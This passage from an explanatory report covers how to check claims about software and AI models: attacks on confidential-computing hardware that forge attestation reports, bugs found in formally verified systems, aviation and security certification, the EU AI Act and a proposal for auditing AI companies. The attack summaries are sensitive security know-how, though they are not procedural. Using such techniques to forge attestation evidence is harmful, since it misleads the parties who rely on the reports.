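Customers can use Nvidia's GPU protection without changing their programs. However, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of its security, describes the underlying system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A recipient can read the source code of a proof checker, but has to rely largely on Nvidia's description of how the GPU protects the weights.

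### Physical attacks

Since October 2025, researchers have broken the main server protections with small devices that fit between the processor and a memory module:

| | Battering RAM (October 2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDRop (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the device | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Memory type | DDR4 (older servers) | DDR5 (current servers) | DDR5 |
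| Affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and indirectly Nvidia GPUs | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Effect | Attacker reads and changes protected memory | Attacker extracts secret keys, including keys that sign reports | Attacker makes the processor use old data; on TDX, can also read protected memory and forge reports |
| Vendor response | Intel and AMD: out of scope | Intel and AMD: out of scope; Nvidia acknowledged the problem | Researchers told Intel and AMD before publication |

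Battering RAM requires only limited physical access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work. The team believed a more advanced device could also attack DDR5 memory, SecurityWeek reported, and DDRop did so within a year.

The TEE.fail attack has the widest consequences for remote attestation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers used it to extract signing keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. An attacker with those keys can run an AI model on an unprotected Nvidia GPU while convincing customers that it is protected. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, though the attacker must control the operating system.

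*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on encrypted memory that lacks a guarantee called freshness. Without it, the processor can check that data is genuine but not that it is the latest version. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine with a back door and gave it the measurement of a trusted one. The hardware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the designers had left out freshness so that the protection could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

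AMD and Intel consider physical attacks such as TEE.fail outside the protection they promised. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no countermeasures, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position on physical attacks. Nvidia's position is less clear. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the company acknowledged the problem, was assessing its impact and was reportedly preparing a statement. Intel had stated the limits of this type of memory encryption in 2021. But vendors and cloud companies present confidential hardware as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers.

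Other attacks require no access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* and *Mior* (2026) describe two attacks on SEV-SNP in which malicious software on the host can read and change protected memory and forge reports. *SKYFALL* describes a third that leaks data from protected virtual machines. A firmware update can often fix such flaws, and the recipient can then refuse reports from older firmware. The recipient cannot exclude a machine whose owner has attached a device to its memory in this way, because its reports look the same as those of any other up-to-date machine.

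### When the party being checked owns the machine

Physical attacks are a more serious risk when the supplier runs the proof checker on its own server. The supplier can open the case whenever it likes, and it has a reason to want the proof accepted. If it extracted a signing key from one of its machines, it could sign reports about checks that never took place. A company that rents a cloud server might reasonably accept the risk of a physical attack, since the attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre.

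If the device company owns the server instead, it can trust the verdict more, but it could attack the hardware to read the supplier's code. A server at an independent cloud provider is usually the best compromise because the provider has little to gain from falsifying the verdict or reading the code. But both companies then depend on the provider's staff and physical security.

The location of the machine therefore belongs in the claim, next to the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues make a similar point in the RFC: a Verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands. The parties can reduce the risk in several ways:

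- **Accept only listed machines.** A certificate from Intel or AMD normally covers any genuine chip, wherever it is. The RFC suggests that an owner endorse only its own devices, or that the Verifier store the keys of individual machines. Intel (2025) similarly suggests that platform owners show which machines they control. The device company could then reject any report that did not come from a known server in the agreed data centre.
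- **Turn on stronger memory checks.** Some recent Intel processors offer a cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel recommends against attacks like Battering RAM. It is only a partial remedy, because De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine with this mode on.
- **Use more than one type of hardware.** Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on chips from different makers. An attacker who wanted a false verdict would then have to break all of them. This makes secrecy worse, however, because breaking any one of them would expose the weights and the test questions.
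- **Inspect the server.** An auditor can examine the machine, seal it and later repeat some of the checks on its own equipment. Once an auditor does this much, the parties may find it simpler to let the auditor run the whole check.

Chip makers could eventually address the weakness behind DDRop by restoring the freshness guarantee for large memories, but a recipient buying a service today cannot assume they will.

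### Choosing a method

The following table compares the four ways of checking a claim. The recipient has to judge the specification and the binding in every case.

| Method | What the producer reveals | Whom the recipient must trust | Cost | Size of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recheck | Code, specification and proof, to the recipient | Developers of the proof checkers | Tens of dollars of machine time for Fermat's Last Theorem | The largest existing proofs |
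| Trusted auditor | Everything to the auditor; specification and verdict to the recipient | The auditor and the checkers' developers | The auditor's fee plus machine time | The same, if the auditor has enough time |
| Protected hardware | Specification and verdict; possibly everything if the hardware fails | Chip maker, whoever can reach the machine, and the developers of the image | Near normal on ordinary processors; 48 times a GPU's price in the 2025 prototype for AI models | Large proofs, if memory allows; AI models that fit on protected GPUs |
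| Zero-knowledge proof | The public statement and some details, such as the proof's size | Designers of the proof system and of the program inside it | About 10,000 times an ordinary check for a simple Lean proof; 71 to 93 times normal for one AI system | Small Lean proofs; some AI models with hundreds of billions of parameters |

The methods in the table run roughly from simplest to most complicated, so the parties should start at the top and move down only when one of them has a specific reason to refuse. A producer that can publish its code and proof should do so. If it can't, an auditor acceptable to both sides is usually the next choice. Protected hardware is suitable when the parties can't agree on an auditor, or when each is keeping a secret from the other, provided that nobody with an interest in the verdict can reach the machine. If they can't find such a machine, a zero-knowledge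 proof may work for a small and stable claim. For a large claim, they will have to agree on an auditor.

For the message library, this rule again leads to an auditor, because only the supplier has a secret to protect. The device company's sepsis network is different if the regulator wants to test it on confidential patient records, because the company would not release its weights and the regulator could not release the records. They could instead run the test in protected hardware at the regulator's laboratory. The company would have to accept a small risk that somebody there would attack the machine to steal the weights, but the regulator would not have to worry that the company had forged the score.

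## Using a verified component in a larger or changed system

After the auditor has checked the proof about the supplier's message library and the hashes match, the device company has to connect the library to its own network code, its sepsis network and an operating system, none of which the proof covers. The library's guarantee will hold in the monitor only if the surrounding code satisfies the proof's assumptions. The device company has to show that it does, because the supplier has never seen that code.

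### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In the monitor, a receiver written by the device company takes each message from the network, copies it into the library's 4,096-byte block of memory and calls the parser with the message's length. The rule for combining the two components is:

```
1.  The receiver always ensures A.
2.  Whenever A holds, the parser ensures G.
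    ------------------------------------------
    The receiver and parser together ensure G.

A:  the length passed to the parser is at most 4,096
G:  the parser reads and writes only inside its block
```

The supplier's proof establishes line 2, and the device company has to establish line 1. Suppose the receiver never copies more than 4,096 bytes, but passes the parser the length stated in the message's header. If an attacker writes 60,000 in the header, the parser reads almost 56,000 bytes past the end of the block. The supplier's theorem is still true, because it covers any message contents, but only if the length is correct. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed the memory of servers running OpenSSL, also came from trusting a stated length.

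The rule needs more care if each component relies on the other. For example, the receiver might wait for the parser's ready signal before sending a message, while the parser waits for a message before signalling. Each will eventually act if the other does, but both could wait for ever. For properties of the form "nothing bad happens", engineers can avoid this problem by showing that both components behave correctly at the start, and that if both have behaved correctly so far, both will do so at the next step.

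RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) describes a real failure of line 1. Common encryption methods are secure only if the calling program never uses the same nonce ("number used once") twice with one key. The Rust library hpke-rs computed its nonces from a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to 0 after 4,294,967,296 messages. A program sending 1,000 messages a second would reach that point in about 50 days, after which no proof about the encryption method would protect it.

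Components of a single library can also fail to fit together. In May 2026, Apple published proofs about two post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in the cryptographic library its devices use. Proving each subroutine separately would not have been enough, because one subroutine might output a number outside the range that the next can handle. The proof work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could in rare cases have let a value go out of range and produced wrong results. Apple says its existing tests might never have revealed it.

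To discharge an assumption means to show that it holds in the finished product. The device company could do this for the message library as follows:

| The library assumes that | How the device company discharges it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The length is at most 4,096 | The receiver rejects longer messages before calling the library | Run-time check |
| Nothing else changes the block during parsing | A proof that no other thread can write to the block | Proof |
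| A request for memory either succeeds or returns an error | A test that makes each request fail in turn | Test |
| At least 16 KB of stack (memory for function calls) is free | Measurements while parsing the longest and most deeply nested messages | Test |
| The processor and operating system match the theorem | The monitor compares them with an approved list when it starts | Run-time check |

A run-time check keeps working after later updates, but somebody has to decide what the monitor does when a message fails the check. It should discard an overlong message and alert the nurse that a reading is missing, since halting would leave the patient unmonitored. The check also has to be correct. If it tested whether length + 4 was at most 4,100, the addition could wrap round, as it did in `fits`. The stack test is the weakest evidence in the table, because it depends on the engineers finding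 the messages that use the most memory.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran a fuzzer that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced operating-system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

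| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code between the verified code and the network or disk) | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client examined the wrong variable and always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program when incompatible libraries were present |
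| Distributed protocols | 0 | – |

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One arose because Verdi's shim worked only if each request arrived in a single piece, although the network may deliver it in several. Another arose when a server tried to recover after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. A function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and no shim bugs.

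A change to verified code can break a feature and still pass verification if the specification does not require that feature. Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated this with a specification bug in IronFleet. They edited seven lines to switch off the feature that stops a server from carrying out a duplicated request twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and they added a comment to the code explaining it. To find such gaps, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and reruns the verifier.

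The interfaces where the bugs occurred typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, so an integrator can test them thoroughly. A toolkit that focused on these interfaces could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The zero in the last row is good evidence for the proofs, because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs, which are common even in mature unverified systems. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. He is right that the study cannot show whether proofs were the best use of the money. Three prototypes are also a small sample, but later cases have followed a similar pattern.

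### The overflow beneath lean-zip

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported on lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. In outline, one of its main theorems is:

```
for every file under 1 GB:
    decompress(compress(file)) = file
```

This theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, not files that an attacker made. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it too, but lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format.

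For the test, a Claude agent received a copy of the program without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not learn that the code was verified and give up. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing almost 106 million tests. The fuzzing revealed no memory errors in the verified code, but it led to the discovery of two bugs elsewhere.

The first was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had written any theorems about. A 156-byte file marked as containing several exabytes of data would make the program run out of memory and stop.

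The second was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24 bytes of memory. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest possible value, the total wrapped round to 23. The program could then read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. This is the same arithmetic error as in `fits`, but it affected every version of Lean 4 rather than one program. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) describes the fix, released on April 14, which replaces the overflow with an out-of-memory error that programs still have to handle.

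Some readers objected that the post's title implied a faulty proof. The theorems were still true, and the bug was not in the kernel, unlike the bug the Lean Language Reference reported in July. Other readers replied that someone who loses money through a buffer overflow does not care which layer contained it, especially if the seller advertised the program as bug-free.

The objectors were right about the proof, but according to the post, lean-zip's announcement had presented the program as verified end to end. That was untrue, because the archive reader had no theorems. Listing the archive reader and the runtime under "left out" would have avoided most of the argument.

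### The dispute over libcrux

Both sides of that argument accepted that Lean had checked the proofs. In a dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, it emerged that the build system had skipped some of the library's proofs.

The company Cryspen develops libcrux and verifies parts of it in a proof language called F*. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one in the nonce counter and one that caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security services.

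In February, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied to the first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argued that bugs in verified libraries tend to appear in the unverified wrappers and platform-specific code. He had introduced one himself, in a substitute for an instruction that some ARM processors lack. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) reports that the bug produced wrong shared keys and invalid signatures. Bhargavan had missed it because his test machines had the instruction and never ran the substitute. He said he knew of no bugs in the verified code and would be interested to hear of any.

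Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) presented three. The simplest concerned how ML-KEM restores a number x that it has compressed to d bits. The standard multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before they divide and then dropping the remainder. The specification added half of 3,329 instead, which is correct only when compressing:

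```
x = 0, d = 1
standard:        (0 * 3329 + 1) / 2     =   0   (remainder dropped)
specification:   (0 * 3329 + 1664) / 2  = 832
```

The Rust code gave the right answer, so a proof that it matched this specification should have failed. But the build settings made F* accept that part of the proof without checking it.

The second bug was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The build did not check this lemma because its module was marked as slow to verify. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the slow checks.

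Bhargavan had written that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code has been reverified. That rule does not protect modules that the build skips. The Rust code was correct in all three cases, so the errors did not by themselves harm users. But a programmer could have broken the decompression code in a later change without any proof failing.

Bhargavan's broader argument has better support. Nine of the 13 vulnerabilities Kobeissi reported were in unverified code. An older library, HACL*, has 245,000 lines of verified F* and about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code in C. In nine years of use, its developers corrected the specifications twice, while users found bugs in the supporting code more often.

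The argument went on for months. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the total to 16 vulnerabilities across six projects and extended the criticism to the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that supports Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

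Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differed in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. A company that wants to use such a library should therefore ask for the log of a complete check, with a list of every module and lemma that the tools accepted without proof.

### How Python keeps verified code verified

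Firefox, Linux and Python all use code from HACL*, and Python's developers have published the rules they follow. Python's *Replace SHA2-224 & 256 with verified code from HACL* records the first step, in which the developers replaced two hash functions for copies of Python that do not use OpenSSL. The verified versions were also faster.

*Algorithm implementations used by the hashlib module* sets out how developers must handle the code. A script copies it from the HACL* project and records the exact version. Nobody may edit the copied files by hand. If Python needs a small change, a developer adds it to the script, which reapplies it whenever it fetches a new version. Larger changes go to HACL*'s developers, who can update the proofs.

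In October 2025, CPython's developers followed this procedure to fix a memory leak, in which a program fails to release memory it has finished using. They brought in a corrected version from HACL* instead of patching their own copy. The leak did not contradict HACL*'s proof of memory safety, which rules out access to memory the program should not touch.

The script makes its edits after verification, so the proofs do not cover them. An auditor should read the script as well as the recorded version number, which is far less work than comparing thousands of lines of edited code.

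Developers can also extend the proofs to the code that calls the library. *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications* (Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues, 2025) describes how SandboxAQ and Cryspen verified important parts of Sandwich, which gives programmers a single interface to several cryptographic libraries. This is a sensible place to add proofs because many bugs appear in wrappers.

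### Which changes need a new proof

The device company will want to change its product, and perhaps the supplier's library too. The effect depends on whether a change alters the library, one of its assumptions or the company's expectations of it:

| Change | Does the theorem still cover the library? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in one of the library's error messages | No, because the bytes differ | Ask the supplier to rerun the proof, which will probably pass |
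| Replace one of the library's subroutines with a faster one | No | Ask for a proof that the new subroutine gives the same results, then rerun the rest |
| Let the receiver refill the block while the library is parsing | Yes, but an assumption is now false | Undo the change or ask for a theorem that allows it |
| Start relying on measurements arriving in order | Yes, but it never covered their order | Ask for a proof of the new property |
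| Fine-tune the sepsis network | Yes | Test the network again |

The third change is the most dangerous because nothing appears to break. The library's hash stays the same, its proof still passes, and the auditor's attestation remains valid until its expiry date. To catch the change, the company has to keep its list of assumptions beside the code and review the list whenever somebody edits the receiver.

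A new version of a component can safely replace the old one if it makes no additional assumptions and keeps all the old guarantees. For example, a library that accepts messages of up to 8,192 bytes can replace one that accepts up to 4,096, provided that its guarantees are the same. If the new version also requires messages to arrive in order, the company using it must show that they do.

Apple relies on this principle when it replaces portable C code with faster, handwritten code for its processors. It proves each new subroutine equivalent to the already verified C version it replaces. Engineers can then improve one subroutine at a time without repeating the whole proof, which took more than 50,000 steps.

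An assumption can also fail without anyone changing the product. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that when US agencies announced cryptographic discoveries in December 2026, the government would not identify the affected algorithms. A company whose security proof assumes that a particular algorithm is strong could not tell from the announcement whether that assumption still held. A proof that the code computes the algorithm correctly would still hold, but it would offer little protection if attackers could break the algorithm.

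Repairing a proof used to be slow because writing one was slow. According to estimates in slides from an OpenSSL Conference talk, each verified component of a secure-connection library takes many years of PhD students' work, and 90% of the time goes into proving memory safety. AI agents have made proof work much faster. For example, the port of CompCert to Lean took six weeks. But the amount of repair work varies with how much of the old proof still works. Moving Anthropic's Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean took thousands of repairs even though the theorem had not changed.

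Rerunning the proof may take little machine time, so people can spend their time on the specification. If the hashes of the specification and the definitions it uses are unchanged, nobody has to read the specification again. If an AI agent changed the specification to make the repair succeed, the supplier has made a new claim, and the device company has to review it from the beginning.

The device company should get a new proof before it releases a patch to the library or a change that breaks one of the library's assumptions, unless the release is an urgent security fix. A change that needs a new proof may also need the regulator's approval. Before signing a contract, the company should ask how long the supplier took to prove its last two releases.

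### Combining claims automatically

Keeping track of these dependencies by hand is hard in a product whose software and AI models change every week. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes using software to track them. Each claim becomes a record containing a property, a description, a method of measurement, a value, the conditions under which it applies, and evidence that includes the hash of the file or AI model concerned. The software then applies rules to calculate the claims for a combined system from the claims for its parts. When somebody changes a part, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it.

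Zhao's example is a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and somebody adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80:

```
(8,000 * 0.95 + 2,000 * 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92
```

If the two accuracy figures are correct, the calculation gives the accuracy of the documents, but not of the chatbot's answers. If most users ask about topics in the new documents, most answers will draw on material with an accuracy of 0.80. The chatbot may also answer incorrectly from an accurate document. Zhao's design therefore also measures accuracy on a sample of live answers. In the example, the error rate rises from 2% to 5% as users move to less familiar topics, and the software automatically restores the previous version.

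Another of the rules is unsound. Zhao combines two AI models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. But the two may fail on different inputs:

| Inputs | First AI model (0.8) | Second AI model (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Wrong | Right |
| 3–6 | Right | Wrong |
| 7–10 | Right | Right |

When the two disagree, the system has to choose between their answers. If it chooses badly each time, it will be right on only four inputs out of ten, a combined score of 0.4. In general, the lowest possible score for such a pair is the sum of the two scores minus 1, or 0 if that is negative.

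Engineers can make the opposite mistake with a backup by assuming that its errors are independent of the first system's. If two sepsis networks each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But two networks trained on records from the same hospital may miss the same unusual patients, in which case the second adds almost nothing. The device company would have to measure how often both networks miss the same patient.

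Under Zhao's rule, the chatbot counts as "truthful" if its documents are accurate and its search usually finds the right one. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a language model can still invent an answer when given the correct document. Software that treats them as proof of truthfulness would approve a chatbot that meets both conditions but makes things up.

Formal proofs are easier to combine than test scores because a proof checker can confirm that one component's guarantee implies the next component's assumption, provided that both use the same definitions. There is no general rule for combining test scores in this way. The device company could still use Zhao's records to find every claim that a change affects, but its engineers would have to decide which claims need new tests.

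## What regulators and certifiers accept

When the device company applies for permission to sell its monitor, the regulator must decide how much credit to give the supplier's proof. If the rules allow none, the company must run every test it would have needed without the proof. Civil aviation and product security both have rules for giving this credit, but AI regulation so far does not.

### Replacing tests in aircraft software

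Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as the usual way to show that an aircraft's software is ready for certification. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). Under the previous version, DO-178B, an applicant could offer a proof instead of a test, but it was entirely up to the applicant to convince the authorities, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). DO-333, a supplement issued with DO-178C, sets out what the proof has to achieve.

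When engineers test a program, they also measure which parts of the code the tests ran. Code that never ran may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four activities:

| Activity | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption has a justification |
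| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output |
| Dataflow | The outputs depend only on the inputs that the designers intended |
| Extraneous | The program contains no code without a requirement behind it |

The "complete" activity would have caught the weak specification of `fits`, because an engineer would have had to state the right answer for every n. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that the activity cannot find every missing requirement. Searching for extraneous code also requires manual review, because no practical tool finds all of it.

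Airbus has replaced some unit tests (tests of single functions) with proofs on the A400M, A380 and A350. During design, an engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each C function, and a proof tool later checks the code against them. These proofs cover source code, so Airbus also analyses the compiler's output. It still tests how the parts work together, including timing and hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that the method took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change. Their evidence comes from the companies involved, and Moy's employer, AdaCore, sells proof tools.

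Dassault experimented with a different use of proof on the flight-control software of its business jets. Engineers wanted to show that a few hundred conditions inside the program would hold even when inputs were abnormal. A tool that calculates ranges of possible values proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers dealt with the rest. Dassault had previously justified these conditions by hand, so it had no testing costs to compare with the cost of the proofs.

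### What the authority inspects

An applicant first submits a plan that lists the tests it wants to replace and the tools it will use. At the end it submits an index of the exact version of every file and a summary of the work, including any unsolved problems. The specifications, proofs and review records usually stay at the applicant's offices. The authority's specialists visit at several stages and trace a sample of requirements through the design and code to the evidence. They spend most of their time checking whether the applicant followed its plan and justified its assumptions, and may never read a proof.

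Aviation certifiers also need grounds for trusting the proof tool, which another standard, DO-330, covers. It has five qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, so it needs a strict level for critical software. A prover can only miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its results also justify dropping other checks on the most critical software. At TQL-5, the applicant writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the installed version does it. At TQL-4, the applicant also needs evidence about how the developer built the tool.

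Formal tools had rarely gone through qualification when NASA Langley, a research centre of the US space agency, began to study the process with encouragement from the Federal Aviation Administration. Between 2014 and 2016, contractors carried out simulated qualifications of two tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk, and published the paperwork as a model for others. NASA Langley also commissioned a similar exercise for Kind 2, a tool that can produce a certificate for each result. The resulting study, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, considered qualifying the small program that checks the certificates instead of Kind 2 itself.

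Qualifying the proof checker suits proofs written by AI agents. An agent would be very hard to qualify, because somebody would have to specify what it does and show that it does it reliably. With a qualified checker, the applicant only has to show that the checker accepted the agent's proof.

### Security certificates and borders

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The vendor writes a document, called a security target, that defines the product and its security claims. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against it, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels:

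| Level | Formal content |
|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL4 | None, but increasing amounts of documentation, testing and attempted attacks |
| EAL5 | A semiformal design, written in a restricted notation with defined meanings |
| EAL6 | Also a formal model of the security rules, with a proof that the modelled product cannot reach an insecure state |
| EAL7 | Also a formal specification of the interfaces and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond |

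Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the source code. The seL4 proofs do cover the source code, but they do not replace the other parts of an EAL7 evaluation, such as a laboratory's attempts to break the product and its inspection of the site where engineers wrote the code.

About thirty governments have agreed to recognise one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which is not legally binding. Since 2014, it has covered evaluations only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product meets requirements that an international group wrote for its type. Formal methods first appear well above both limits. If a French body certifies a smart card at EAL7, Japan has agreed to recognise only the part up to EAL2, so a vendor that paid for formal work may get no credit for it there. The limit is understandable because the higher levels depend heavily on the skill of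 one laboratory, and other governments can't easily check its work.

The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and has replaced the national schemes for the same products. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them, normally for up to five years, and its holder has to keep watching for vulnerabilities. The EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how capable an attacker the laboratory assumed when it looked for weaknesses. A "high" certificate therefore may not involve any formal methods, and a recipient who wants to know has to read the list of assurance components on it.

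### Building one certificate on another

A bank card consists of a chip from one company and software from another. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory that assesses the card relies on the chip's existing certificate:

1. The chip's laboratory writes a report for reuse, which describes the attacks it tried and the conditions the software must meet.
2. The chip maker gives the software company a guide to those conditions, for example that the software must check certain results twice.
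3. The card's laboratory reads the confidential report and confirms that the software meets each condition.
4. It then attacks the finished card, without repeating the whole evaluation of the chip.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning done by people. It would suit the supplier and the device company, because the supplier's secrets would pass only between laboratories. The reuse report goes out of date as attacks improve, so laboratories usually require one less than 18 months old.

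A flaw in the lower layer affects everything built on it. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University announced that a certified library from the chip maker Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made many of them practical to break. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to pass on

Under the EU AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is its provider. The device company would be the provider of the sepsis monitor, which would probably count as high-risk because medical devices of this kind need an outside assessment. The Act's main duties to share information are:

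| From | To | What they must share |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Hospital or other user | Instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and security, and known risks |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Authority that asks with reasons | Technical documentation, which the provider keeps for ten years, and logs |
| Supplier of a component or tool | Provider of the high-risk system | Whatever information and technical access the provider needs to comply, under a written agreement |
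| Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Company building on it | Its capabilities and limits, and the information needed to integrate it |

The third row probably covers the message library, unless the supplier publishes the library under a free and open-source licence. An authority can ask for a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found other methods insufficient. It must then protect any trade secrets.

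A hospital may become the provider if it substantially modifies the monitor. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the official check before sale) and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A hospital that fine-tuned the sepsis network on its own patients' records could therefore take over the provider's duties without having the files behind the original claims. The device company would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information. If the company wants hospitals to fine-tune the network, it can describe the permitted changes in its original assessment, and changes within those limits are not substantial. Companies also become providers if they put their own name on a high-risk system or give an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose.

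The duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). These now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Medical devices were in the second group under the original Act, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying less of the Act to them, so the device company should check which duties will apply.

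**No major AI law in Europe or the United States gives a formal proof special weight.** The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and lets the provider choose its evidence. A provider that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply. A provider with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme, such as EUCC, is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them. A proof could therefore help indirectly as part of an EUCC evaluation, but a proof alone doesn't create this presumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and neither treats proofs differently from other evidence.

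### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Most of what an AI company claims about safety has no proof for an authority to accept. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors examine these claims using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Access | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost | Ready (as of January 2026) |
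|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system for a few weeks; some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals for months; safety cases, logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All AI models, including their weights, and any process or decision, over several years | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
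| AAL-4, very high | Everything, plus unannounced inspections and evidence from the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. Formal verification appears only at AAL-4, where verified software would keep tamper-evident records of what the company's computers had done. The proof would cover the record-keeping software, so auditors would still have to judge the AI models by other means.

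The proposal is more detailed than most on how to keep secrets. Auditors might work at the company's offices or on laptops that it monitors, and only part of the team might see the most sensitive files. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Protected hardware could hide the auditor's tests from the company, though it had so far been tried only on small systems. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors do.

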